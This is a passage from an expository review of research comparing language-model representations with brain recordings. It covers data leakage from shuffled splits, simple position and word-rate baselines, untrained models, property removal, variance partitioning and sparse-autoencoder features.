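Researchers can also commit this fallacy when they say *what* information a layer and a region share. A layer that predicts group 2, the regions that respond consistently only to longer stretches of text, does not necessarily contain information about how words combine, even if a layer with that information would predict group 2. Concluding that it does is affirming the consequent again, and a form of reverse inference. To support that conclusion, researchers have to show that a layer without the information would predict the region less well. That means ruling out much simpler things that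 both the layer and the brain might reflect, such as how fast the words arrive or how far into the passage the reader has got.

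## How much of the match is about language at all

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, tested simple explanations of this kind on the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used in 2021. They concluded that several influential results came from the way researchers had chosen their test data. Even with better test data, a few numbers about position and length, with static word embeddings added in one case, predicted most of what GPT-2 XL could predict. (GPT-2 XL is the largest version of GPT-2, and static embeddings are the kind that ignores context.)

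The three datasets are small:

| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording method | fMRI | ECoG | fMRI |
| People | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Text | 168 passages of three or four sentences | 52 sentences of eight words | 8 stories |
| Data points | 627 sentences | 416 words | 1,317 images |
| Places in the brain | 13,553 voxels | 97 electrodes | 60 areas |

The passages come from two experiments, one with 384 sentences and nine readers, the other with 243 sentences and six readers. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap.

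A single layer of GPT-2 XL produces 1,600 numbers per token, more than the number of data points in any of these datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary regression, without the ridge penalty that limits overfitting. Hadidi and colleagues tried both and found that GPT-2 XL predicted new passages and stories better with the penalty. They used ridge regression for most of their analysis.

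### How test data can leak

In a *contiguous split*, researchers set aside whole passages, sentences or stories as test data. In a *shuffled split*, they set aside data points at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test data while the first and third are used to fit the regression. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits.

Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. For example, a reader may be sleepy during one passage and alert during the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voxel responds to the four sentences of the first passage with 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and to those of the second with 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. If the second sentence of each passage is in the test data, we can ignore the text and average the passage's other three responses. This predicts 0.23 and 0.77, which are close to the true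 values of 0.3 and 0.9. If the whole second passage is in the test data, this method doesn't work because there are no other responses from that passage to average.

Hadidi and colleagues measured the effect with a baseline that contains only the order of the data. Each sentence has its own entry in a long list, and some of its value spills over to neighbouring sentences in the same passage. For two passages of three sentences, A and B, the first four representations might look like this:

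| Sentence | Representation |
|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| A3 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.1 |

These numbers would stay the same if every word of the text changed. If A2 is the only sentence from passage A in the test data, the regression can fit weights for the first three entries from A1 and A3, and it will predict a similar response to A2. If the whole of passage A is in the test data, those three entries are zero in all the data used for fitting. The regression then cannot learn their weights and predicts the same average response for every sentence in A, so the baseline always scores zero with contiguous splits.

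With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets, and GPT-2 XL never did significantly better. This held for both kinds of regression and for three ways of combining several tokens' representations into one. With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's score dropped too, but stayed significantly above zero.

GPT-2 XL can benefit from the same leak because it processes each sentence together with the earlier sentences of the passage, so neighbouring sentences tend to get similar representations. Under shuffling, the baseline accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passages, over 50 percent in the sentences and nearly all of it in the stories. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, explained that shuffling gives a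 model credit for predicting any brain activity that lasts through a passage, including activity unrelated to reading.

Some of the overlap may still be real. Sentences in one passage also share a topic, so some of the activity that the baseline predicts may be a response to that topic. With shuffled splits, nobody can separate this response from the effects of sleepiness or a drifting signal.

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only one of them clearly said so. The practice is mostly confined to these three datasets. They found shuffled splits in just one of 28 studies that used other recordings.

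### The best layers become the worst

In the passage data, shuffling changed which of GPT-2 XL's layers best predicted brain activity. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers did best, but with contiguous splits, the middle layers did. This matters more for interpreting models than an equal rise in every layer's score would. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores across the model's 48 layers, where −1 would mean a complete reversal.

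| How the researchers combined tokens | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Average | −0.86 | 0.57 | −0.65 |
| Sum | −0.85 | 0.52 | −0.44 |

A researcher looking for the layers of GPT-2 XL that share information with the language network could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same model, text and recordings. Toneva and Wehbe's rule of comparing a network only with itself does not prevent this, because the reversal happens within one network. Feghhi and colleagues suggest that a shuffled score mostly reflects whether a representation groups sentences from the same passage together and keeps different passages apart. Layers probably differ in how strongly they do this. The ECoG sentences are less affected, perhaps because neighbouring samples resemble each other less in ECoG than in fMRI.

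With contiguous splits, next-word prediction also no longer correlated reliably with brain scores among models that use context. A correlation appeared only when the researchers included static word embeddings as well, so it mainly reflects the gap between models with and without context. This removes one of the main pieces of evidence for the claim that the brain is optimised for prediction. It doesn't affect the similar correlation that Antonello and Huth found, because they used other recordings and tested on a separate story.

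Models like GPT-2 also lost their advantage over models like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a given word. Some of that advantage came from representing each sentence by its last token alone, which in the passages is always a full stop. Even with contiguous splits, GPT-style models scored significantly higher in 51 percent of the pairwise comparisons on the passages when only the last token was used, but in fewer than 10 percent when the tokens were averaged or summed.

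### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits stop information from leaking between neighbouring samples, but they don't remove simple properties that recur in every passage. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline, which contains only position and word rate:

- For the passages, it has the sentence's place in the passage and its number of words.
- For the sentences, it has the word's place from first to eighth, along with a value that rises steadily from word to word.
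- For the stories, it has values that rise at the start of a story and then level off, and the number of words in each two-second stretch.

There are good reasons to expect such features to predict brain activity. A longer sentence means more reading in the same four seconds. The researchers who collected the ECoG recordings had reported that activity in many electrodes builds up over a sentence. Antonello and colleagues had noticed that the fMRI signal changes with position during the first 100 seconds of a story, and they left those seconds out of their test data.

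This baseline did about as well as static word embeddings on the passages. On the sentences it rivalled language models that use context, and on the stories it beat them.

To find out whether the baseline and GPT-2 XL predict the *same* activity, the researchers used variance partitioning and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − max[(R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model), 0]

As before, R² is the share of variance explained in new recordings. The top of the fraction is the share GPT-2 XL explains beyond the simple features, and the bottom is the share GPT-2 XL explains alone. The max keeps the result from exceeding 100 percent when adding GPT-2 XL makes the prediction worse. If the two together predict worse than GPT-2 XL alone, the researchers use GPT-2 XL's own score for R²(both), so that overfitting doesn't make the simple features seem to account for more of that score than they do.

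In the 2024 version of the analysis of the 384-sentence experiment, sentence position, sentence length and static word embeddings together explained 2.85 percent of the variance. GPT-2 XL alone explained 3.15 percent, and all of them together explained 3.62 percent. GPT-2 XL added 0.77 percentage points to the simple features, or 24 percent of what it explained alone, and the simple features accounted for the other 76 percent. Feghhi and colleagues report 81 percent rather than 76 because they averaged the percentages of individual readers.

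The 2026 results, all with contiguous splits, are:

| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Position, word rate and static word embeddings | Position and word rate | Position and word rate |
| Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance they account for | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Where adding GPT-2 XL significantly helps | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | Nowhere |

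The main results were similar for three other models, including one from Meta's Llama family.

The share of the match in the middle row is partly about language, because static word embeddings carry information about what words mean. Feghhi and colleagues found that position and length alone accounted for 39 percent of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in one passage experiment and 61 percent in the other. Adding word embeddings raised these figures to 81 and 90 percent. Much of the match on the passages could therefore come from the meanings of single words, and rather little of it requires information about how words combine.

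Position can also predict content, because passages in one of the experiments present their information in a consistent order and many of the ECoG sentences have a similar structure. The build-up of activity over those sentences may itself reflect the reader putting the meaning together. A high percentage therefore shows that these recordings can't distinguish language processing from something simpler. It doesn't show that the simpler explanation is right.

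The figure for the stories means very little. Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted none of the 60 areas significantly better than a constant did, so there was almost no explained variance to account for. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage becomes unstable in such cases.

The researchers also built a representation of each sentence's grammar by averaging GPT-2 XL's representations of 100 other sentences that had the same structure but different content words. Position and word rate accounted for over 80 percent of what this representation explained in the passages, and adding it to the baseline improved the prediction in almost no voxels. Without the baseline, someone interpreting the model could easily have been misled into concluding that GPT-2 XL and the language network share information about grammar.

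### Why untrained models score well

Untrained models had reached about half of the noise ceiling in the 2021 comparison. Some researchers took this as a sign that the transformer design itself makes a network more like the brain. With contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for over 98 percent of what untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve predictions in any voxel, electrode or area.

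Feghhi and colleagues explain how a random network can hold this information. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token according to its position in the text. In an untrained model these lists are random, but the fifth token gets the same list in every passage, so sentences at the same position in different passages end up with similar representations.

A function in the first layer turns values that average zero into values with a positive average, so their sum over a sentence tends to grow with the sentence's length. If each token adds 0.1 on average to some entry (an invented figure), the total is about 1.0 for 10 tokens and about 1.5 for 15. A regression can use such totals to predict any response that grows with sentence length.

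The earlier explanation, that untrained models succeed because of how they tokenize text and because they have many attention heads, relied on shuffled train-test splits. In these recordings, the information an untrained model shares with a reader's brain seems to be almost entirely about a sentence's position and length.

### How far the criticism reaches

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets and say their results do not imply a failure of the whole field. The datasets have so few data points that a large model is more likely to overfit than a baseline with only a few numbers, which may have made GPT-2 XL look worse than it is. Other studies have people listen to engaging stories, often for many hours, and several report that models that predict words better also predict the brain better.

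*Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (Nastase, 2025) responded to a preprint of the paper. Nastase called the preprint "unequivocally correct" about certain errors in earlier work but worried that readers would use it to dismiss encoding models altogether. The review lists more than a dozen studies that used contiguous splits or a completely separate test story, including work by Caucheteux, Huth and Toneva. Nastase helped write several of these studies and described the selection as biased by personal familiarity, but the later count of 28 studies supports Nastase's point.

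Nastase also called the three datasets "weird" and "oddball". In the passages and ECoG sentences, people read short, simplified text in fixed blocks, and the timing of those blocks may affect the recordings more than the content does. That would favour a baseline that includes position and word rate.

Another objection is to the use of voxels from the language network in all the analyses. Nastase argued that the usual test for locating this network selects voxels with a uniformly high response to sentences, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose response varies with the content. Language models can also predict responses in many voxels outside the network. Hadidi and colleagues reply that responses in the network do vary reliably between sentences, but they accept that simple baselines may have an advantage in the network.

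I think these objections are a good defense of much of the field, but not of the results from the three datasets. They also don't show that position is harmless elsewhere. Many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016, but fewer have controlled for position, and listeners' responses change at the start of stories in other datasets too.

### Models trained on proteins and code

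If the match came only from general properties of sequences, models trained on something other than language should match the brain too. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested three models that had learned to fill in hidden items, as BERT does, but in protein sequences instead of text. Their brain scores on the 243-sentence passage data were 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model.

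This is good evidence that training on text matters, but weaker evidence that the match reflects how people process language. Parra used five test sets without saying whether sentences from the same passage stayed in the same set. If they did not, a text model, unlike a protein model, could gain from recognising that two sentences share a topic. A protein model's vocabulary is also made for amino acids, so English sentences are a very unnatural input for it. Parra also found that removing position information from text models lowered their scores by up to 0.4, and took this to show that sentence structure matters. But we would also expect this drop if position itself predicts the recordings.

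A later experiment avoids most of these problems. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2 from scratch. Five learned from simple English stories, and the others from Python, C, assembly language or machine code. All of them split text into tokens in the same way, and the test data kept passages and stories together. The table gives raw correlations averaged over all 12 layers:

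| Recordings | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| A newer fMRI set of 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| ECoG sentences | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Training on English helped on the first two datasets, where its advantage over training on code was clearly significant. Its advantage over no training was similar in size but, with only three untrained models, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Training on English did not help on the ECoG sentences, which fits the finding that word position predicts most of what a model can predict there.

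On the passages, an untrained model scores about half as high as one trained on English, and on the 1,000 sentences it scores more than four fifths as high. Learning English therefore improves the match on some recordings, but a positive score alone is poor evidence that a model has learned English. Parra recommends reporting how much a model gains over an untrained copy of itself.

### A stricter test with four levels

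Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed a more demanding standard, called L-PACT. To pass, a model's representations have to meet four requirements:

1. They predict new brain recordings better than simple features and better than every control.
2. They reproduce the pattern of similarities between different places in the brain, again better than every control.
3. Removing a property from them, such as how predictable each word is, harms the prediction of matching brain responses more than that of other responses.
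4. They come reasonably close to the level at which brain recordings agree with one another.

The controls include random numbers, random numbers that change slowly over time, and real representations that Jia shifted in time or computed from shuffled words. Jia applied the test to six small models and three sets of recordings from people watching films, listening to a podcast or listening to stories. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four levels, and Jia classified all of them as explained by the controls.

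Jia checked that the test could give positive results, since a test that nothing can pass would tell us little. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four levels. In the film recordings, Jia used brain activity from one session in place of the language model and compared it with activity from another. The substituted brain activity passed the second level in 744 of 864 comparisons. In the podcast recordings, however, one person's brain activity failed the same check against another's overall, so a language model's failure there means little.

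The result rests mostly on the story recordings, which used MEG and account for 134 of the 146 comparisons. The other two datasets account for six each. After exclusions, each dataset had only one independent unit left for comparing models with controls, so there was no way to tell how much the result would vary between people.

"Explained by controls" is also a misleading description of much of this evidence. Only 35 of 138 raw correlations between predictions and recordings were above zero, and the average score in the MEG data was almost exactly zero, so in most cases there was no match for the controls to explain. The rule is also harsh because it uses the best of several noisy controls, which will sometimes score well by luck. When Jia used the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of 414 comparisons passed the first level.

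A month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings with eight models. This time 67 of 432 comparisons beat the controls on prediction, all in the film and podcast recordings. But when Jia averaged the results for each person, the models did worse than the best control in all three datasets, and their raw correlations were still indistinguishable from zero. The two analyses show how strong a result has to be to survive these controls, but they provide much less evidence about recordings that language models predict well.

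### Controls to run before interpreting a layer

For someone who wants to learn about a model from its match with the brain, these findings suggest several checks:

1. Hold out whole passages or stories, and say so. Nastase also suggests harder tests, such as new people or test words that never appeared in the fitting data.
2. Choose the best layer on different data from the final test. Hadidi and colleagues followed the 2021 study in using the test data for this, although they found nearly identical results when they did not.
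3. Make sure that the layer predicts the recordings at all, in most of the people, before dividing its score by a ceiling or calculating percentages.
4. Try more than one way of combining tokens, since this can change which model or layer comes out ahead.
5. Compare the layer with the same layer in several untrained copies of the model.
6. Add position, word rate and other simple features to the regression, and measure what the layer predicts beyond them. For speech, these should include the sounds of the words.

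The last check requires a change to the regression. Ordinary ridge regression has one penalty for all its inputs, which puts a baseline with five numbers at a disadvantage beside a layer with 1,600. Hadidi and colleagues therefore used *banded ridge regression*, which gives each set of features its own penalty:

‖y − Z₁w₁ − Z₂w₂‖² + λ₁‖w₁‖² + λ₂‖w₂‖²

*Z*₁ holds the simple features and *Z*₂ the layer's representations. The regression can give sentence length a large weight while keeping the layer's many weights small. Researchers should repeat the regression for every layer they want to compare, because layers may differ in how much information they contain about position and length.

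The choice of simple features for the baseline also depends on the claim. If a researcher thinks that a layer shares information with the brain about how words combine, the baseline should include static word embeddings as well. Otherwise, the match could come from the meanings of single words. Each added feature makes overfitting more likely, so a study with a few hundred sentences per person may be too small to support the claim even if it is true.

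## What information models and brains share

If a model predicts brain activity better than position, word rate and an untrained copy of itself can, the model and the brain probably share some information about language. That information could be the meanings of words, the grammar of sentences or the mood of a scene, and researchers can't tell which from the brain score alone. *Back to the Feature* argues that the usual practice of summarising a match in one number hides what drives it, and Toneva calls such scores useful but potentially misleading. On this view, researchers need to break a brain score into parts before they can use it to interpret a model.

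Researchers have two main ways to identify what information models and brains share. One is to remove a property from the model's representations and measure how much of the match with brain activity disappears. The other is variance partitioning, in which they take a second set of features whose meaning is known and measure how much of the same brain activity both the features and the model's representations can predict.

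### Removing a property

In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) removed six properties of sentences from BERT's representations: length, the depth of the grammatical tree, the sequence of top-level phrases, the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. The brain data came from fMRI scans of 18 people listening to an 8,267-word story.

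The removal uses a regression of its own, which predicts each entry of the representation from the property's label. The researchers then subtract the prediction:

residual = W − Tθ

*W* contains BERT's representations, with one row per word, *T* contains each word's label, and θ contains the fitted weights. In an invented example, one entry averages 0.6 in past-tense sentences and 0.2 in present-tense sentences. After the subtraction, its average is the same in both, so a linear regression can't use it to tell the tenses apart. Tense then can't contribute to a linear prediction of brain activity, although a more flexible method might still recover the tense.

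Probes confirmed that the removal worked. Before the removal, a classifier using layer 9 identified whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with 96 percent accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was 53 percent, close to chance.

Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered brain alignment in every layer. Removing a made-up property with random values did not. This shows that the subtraction does no harm by itself, but the control is weak because random values have almost nothing to do with the representations, which left almost nothing to subtract. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that their method also removes anything correlated with the property. Most of the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence, as does much else in a story, such as who the sentence is about. Giving each sentence a random label would have been a stricter test.

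They also asked which properties explain why some layers match the brain better than others. For each property, they measured how much removing it lowered the probe's accuracy and brain alignment in each of BERT's 12 layers, then correlated the two drops across layers. Over the whole brain, the correlation was 0.45 for top-level phrases and 0.44 for tree depth, but only 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four. They concluded that syntax is mostly responsible for the peak in the middle layers. Twelve layers is a small sample for comparing correlations of this size, but GPT-2 gave similar results. Much of the match remained after they removed all six properties, so BERT and the listeners must share other information too.

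### Text models and the auditory cortex

Removal is especially useful for explaining a puzzling match, such as the one between text-only models and the auditory cortex. Taken at face value, this match would mean that a text model has learned something about how words sound.

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) investigated this with fMRI recordings of six people who both read and listened to the same stories. In the reading sessions, each word stayed on the screen for as long as the narrator took to say it. The researchers tested three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models (Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper). They removed simple properties of the text and the sound from each model's representations and measured brain alignment again.

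The researchers concluded that the text models matched the auditory cortex "almost exclusively" because of simple textual properties, above all the number of letters. Longer words tend to have more sounds, so a regression can use information about letters to predict a response to sound. When the researchers tried to predict properties of the sound directly from BERT and GPT-2, they did no better than a constant guess, so the match with the auditory cortex did not show that the models process sound.

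Toneva describes the result more dramatically in the 2026 essay, writing that the ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished" when the group disrupted a text model's information about word length. The essay gives no figures, and those in the earlier paper are less clear-cut. Removing the number of letters alone reduced the models' match with the auditory cortex by more than 30 percent, and removing the number of words reduced it by more than 25 percent. Word length therefore probably explains the match together with other simple properties. The measure of word length counts all the letters in a two-second scan, which increase when the narrator speaks faster as well as when the words are longer, so part of its effect is an effect of word rate.

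The explanation is convincing partly because the same removal had little effect elsewhere. In one reader, whose results the paper maps across the cortex, removing the number of letters from BERT eliminated 80 to 100 percent of the match with early visual areas, but at most 20 percent of the match with language regions. Text models in general kept most of their match with language regions. Speech models, by contrast, kept a significant match with the auditory cortex that none of the simple properties explained, but their match with language regions fell to chance. Someone who looked only at the original scores could easily have concluded that speech models and language regions share information about meaning.

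*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* reports a result that doesn't fit so neatly. It used features that measure how much each earlier word influenced a model's prediction of the next one. These features predicted the primary auditory cortex better than any other area, at about 60 percent of the noise ceiling, and part of that prediction remained after the researchers accounted for a set of acoustic features. The match may therefore involve more than sound, but the remainder could still come from a simple property that the acoustic features didn't include.

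Researchers who work in the other direction, identifying words from brain recordings, face a similar problem. The leading systems cut the recording into windows that start exactly when each word starts, so the overlap between neighbouring windows reveals how long each word lasted. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) reports that these systems did about as well with random noise as with brain recordings. When the researchers replaced the recordings with only each word's duration, the correct word was among the top ten guesses 61 percent of the time for a list of 50 words, where chance is 20 percent, and 30 percent of the time for 250 words, where chance is 4 percent.

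### Dividing up the explained variance

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) uses variance partitioning to estimate how much of LLaMA2-7B's match with the brain concerns the meanings of words. It compares the model's representations with a human-readable description of meaning.

That description came from *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), which gives every content word a score from 0 to 6 on each of 65 properties, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. Each score is the average of ratings from four language models, which rate the word in its context. "Knife" therefore gets different scores in a sentence about an injury and a sentence about chopping vegetables. To check the scores, the researchers asked 921 people to rate 323 word-property pairs, with and without context. The correlation between the scores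 and the average human rating was 75 to 81 percent of the highest value that the disagreement between raters allows. One of the four models also wrote the context sentences, which may have made agreement somewhat easier.

Seven people listened to autobiographical stories during fMRI. Kolling and Toneva fitted three regressions for each voxel on nine of the stories, using layer 15 of LLaMA2-7B (*L*), the 65 properties (*S*), or both together (*L+S*), and tested them on a tenth story. They squared the correlations to get the explained variance, r², and divided it into three parts:

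- unique to the model: U(L) = r²(L+S) − r²(S)
- unique to the properties: U(S) = r²(L+S) − r²(L)
- shared: C = r²(L) + r²(S) − r²(L+S)

In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe estimated overlap in the same way as the last line, but with matching accuracy instead of explained variance. Over the whole brain, LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039 of the variance, the properties explained 0.028, and the two together explained 0.039.

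| Part | Calculation | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 0.039 − 0.028 | 0.011 |
| Unique to the properties | 0.039 − 0.039 | 0.0007 |
| Shared | 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 | 0.028 |

The second line seems wrong only because the printed totals are rounded. For example, if the model explained 0.0387 and the model and properties together explained 0.0394, both would be printed as 0.039 despite differing by 0.0007. The shared part is 71 percent of what LLaMA2-7B explains and 98 percent of what the properties explain.

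This is much more informative than a brain score, because a researcher could use 65 ratings with ordinary names to predict most of the brain activity that layer 15 can predict. But the 71 percent is limited evidence about the model. The layer predicts about 4 percent of the variation in the recordings, and the partition doesn't measure anything in the layer that doesn't help with that prediction. The result shows that the layer and the ratings predict much of the same activity, but not that LLaMA2-7B represents pleasantness or colour as such, or uses them to predict text.

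The properties may account for the shared part partly because their scores rise with the number of content words in a scan. Function words such as "the" score zero on every property, and the scores for all the words in a scan are added together. Kolling and Toneva found that this effect raises the correlations between the properties, although the strongest pairs, such as "pleasant" and "happy", are the same without it. They did not include word rate as a separate set of features in the partition, so we don't know how much of the shared part it accounts for. Two of the four rating models also belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B, so the shared part could include some peculiarity of that family.

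The part unique to the model is even harder to interpret. It could be grammar, but it could also come from the longer context, since LLaMA2-7B had at least 256 words and the rating models had only ten tokens. Giving both the same context would help separate these explanations.

The method also doesn't readily show which meanings the model and the brain share. Removing a single property barely changed the result, and the largest effect, for a property called "number", was about 3 percent of the shared part. Removing the 20 most important properties together reduced the shared part by 27 percent, although their individual effects add up to only 17 percent. The properties overlap considerably (the scores for "landmark" and "scene" have a correlation of 0.82), so when one is removed, others make up for it. However, in the brain as a whole and in three of four language regions, the ten most concrete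 properties, such as "face" and "body", shared more with the model than the ten most abstract.

With linear regressions and plenty of data, removal and partitioning give equivalent results. The explained variance lost by removing a property equals the shared part C, and what remains equals U(L). But people tend to interpret the overlap differently under the two methods. If most of the past-tense sentences in a story are about the narrator's childhood, removing tense also removes some information about childhood, and researchers may credit tense with the whole loss. Calling that variance "shared", as partitioning does, doesn't imply that tense alone accounts for it. To separate tense from topic, researchers would need to add topic as a third set of features and use stories in which the two vary independently.

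### Word meaning against syntax

Researchers disagree about whether the match depends mainly on what words mean or on how grammar combines them. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, using GPT-2 XL and the passage recordings, in which ten people read 627 sentences. They gave the model an altered version of each sentence, then used the regression to predict the brain's response to the original.

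They altered the sentences in 16 ways. Some alterations swapped neighbouring words or reversed the whole sentence. Others deleted everything except the nouns, or everything except function words like "in" and "to". They also replaced sentences with a paraphrase, another sentence on the same topic, or an unrelated one. Losing the content words reduced prediction accuracy the most, while changing the word order or removing function words had much less effect. An altered sentence might also lead to a bad prediction because the regression had not been fitted on anything like it, so they repeated the analysis with regressions fitted on altered sentences and found much the same pattern.

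Kauf and colleagues followed the 2021 procedure of Schrimpf and colleagues, which holds out individual sentences rather than whole passages. Sentences from the same passage share many content words. Those words would help a regression identify the passage and predict any activity that lasts through it, even when the sentences are scrambled. This leak would produce the same pattern as a real effect of word meaning. Still, Feghhi and colleagues kept passages together and found that static word embeddings, combined with position and length, accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL could predict, so Kauf and colleagues' conclusion may well be right.

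In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy trained BERT a little further on various tasks, then predicted its representations of 384 sentences from the brain activity of eight readers. Training on standard tasks, such as answering questions, made the representations harder to predict on average. Training on text with the words of each paragraph shuffled made them easier to predict. Probes showed that this shuffled training also removed much of BERT's information about grammatical structure, although BERT still had more of it than static embeddings do.

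Gauthier and Levy reject the conclusion that the brain doesn't represent syntax. They suggest that fMRI may be too slow to detect syntactic processing, that a linear regression may miss it, or that people may have read superficially because they were asked only to think about each sentence's meaning. Another possible explanation is that the regression predicts the model's representation from brain scans. Discarding information that a scan can't reveal makes the rest of the representation easier to predict, even if the model has gained no information that the brain has.

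These results are compatible with the finding by Oota, Gupta and Toneva that syntax explains the peak in the middle layers, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that word meaning contributes 0.10 to the brain score of every layer, while syntax contributes 0.01 in layer 2, 0.03 in layer 7 and 0.01 in layer 12. Word meaning then accounts for most of the match in every layer, but syntax still explains why the score peaks in layer 7.

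According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, every part of the brain's language network is sensitive to both grammatical structure and word meaning. No region in the network can therefore serve as a reference for grammar alone. This seriously limits a method that interprets a model's layer by the function of the brain region it predicts.

### Matching single features to places in the brain

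In 2026, several teams combined brain recordings with sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features that are easier to interpret than its original entries. This let them test which of a layer's features predict activity at a given place in the brain.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used about 32,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Eight people in a powerful scanner listened to 200 sentences, hearing each one three times. For each voxel, the researchers selected a small set of features that predicted its responses, and added the sentence's average surprisal as another predictor. In their first analysis, about 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as all 2,304 entries of the layer's original representation.

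A person can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature responds to descriptions of places and scenes. The regressions selected it for 156 of 160 voxels that earlier work had found to respond more to abstract sentences, and, as expected, stronger activation of the feature predicted a weaker response. A feature for emotional talk had the opposite effect in 144 of the voxels.

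The researchers also used the method to study 160 voxels that responded reliably to language but that nobody had been able to characterise. Of these, 32 shared a set of features about people, such as pronouns and descriptions of relationships. The researchers then searched 1,490 similar voxels without regard to their location. In five of the eight listeners, 143 of the 178 voxels with the same pattern of features lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that other experiments associate with thinking about other people's minds. Of the 86 voxels that the features predicted well but with a different pattern, only 20 lay in that area. The other three listeners had few or no matching voxels.

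The results for the language network are more informative about the model. The autoencoder arranges its features from general to specific, and the regressions relied heavily on the first 128, which are 0.4 percent of the total. Gemma and the listeners may therefore share mostly the broad outline of a sentence's content. But one voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI could blur finer distinctions even if the brain makes them. Some of the most widely used features were not about content, including two that track the number of tokens in a sentence. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, the token count here indicates rare words. In the middle frontal gyrus, surprisal alone predicted the responses about as well as surprisal and features together.

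In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested predictions they had written down in advance. They used features from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B to predict brain recordings of eight people listening to 27 stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, and two people checked a sample. In the best layer of GPT-2 XL, the features about meaning reached a correlation of 0.285 with the recordings, or 94 percent of the 0.304 that all the features reached together. Syntactic features reached 0.127, and an equally large random selection of features reached 0.198. Features about words apart from their context added nothing beyond what the other features provided. If that is right, the meaning that GPT-2 XL shares with the brain depends on context, which a static word embedding can't capture.

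The researchers then divided the features about meaning into five groups (concrete things, events, emotions, social life and space) and the language areas into five regions. Based on earlier brain-imaging studies, they expected a strong match in 10 of the 25 combinations of group and region. Seven combinations were significant, and six of those were among the ten. If the seven had been spread at random, the probability of at least six falling among the ten would be 0.7 percent.

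That is an impressive result for such a flexible method, but the paper contains two inconsistencies. It lists eight significant combinations, all predicted, but also gives a count of seven, including one that was not predicted. It also reports that disabling the features about meaning lowers the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explains only 0.092. A squared correlation can't fall below zero, so at least one of these figures must measure something else. Neither problem affects the comparison of 0.285 with 0.304.

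*Back to the Feature* used ECoG, which can also show when a feature matters. As people listened to a story, the features that predicted brain activity differed between the temporal and frontal language areas, and between the times before and after a word began. The researchers could not see these differences in the entries of the original representation. Each entry mixes several kinds of information, so all areas and moments seemed to depend on much the same entries. Anyone who tried to interpret a single entry by finding the brain area it predicts would have the same problem.

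### Models as model organisms

All of these studies interpret the model, at least in part, before they compare it with the brain. Toneva argues for this order as a principle in the 2026 essay that proposes treating language models as *model organisms*. Researchers build a traditional computational model around a mechanism they believe in, then test whether it explains the data. With a language model, they first have to find out what it computes, then disturb a particular part of that computation and see whether the match with the brain changes. If the initial match is too poor, they can improve it by brain-tuning.

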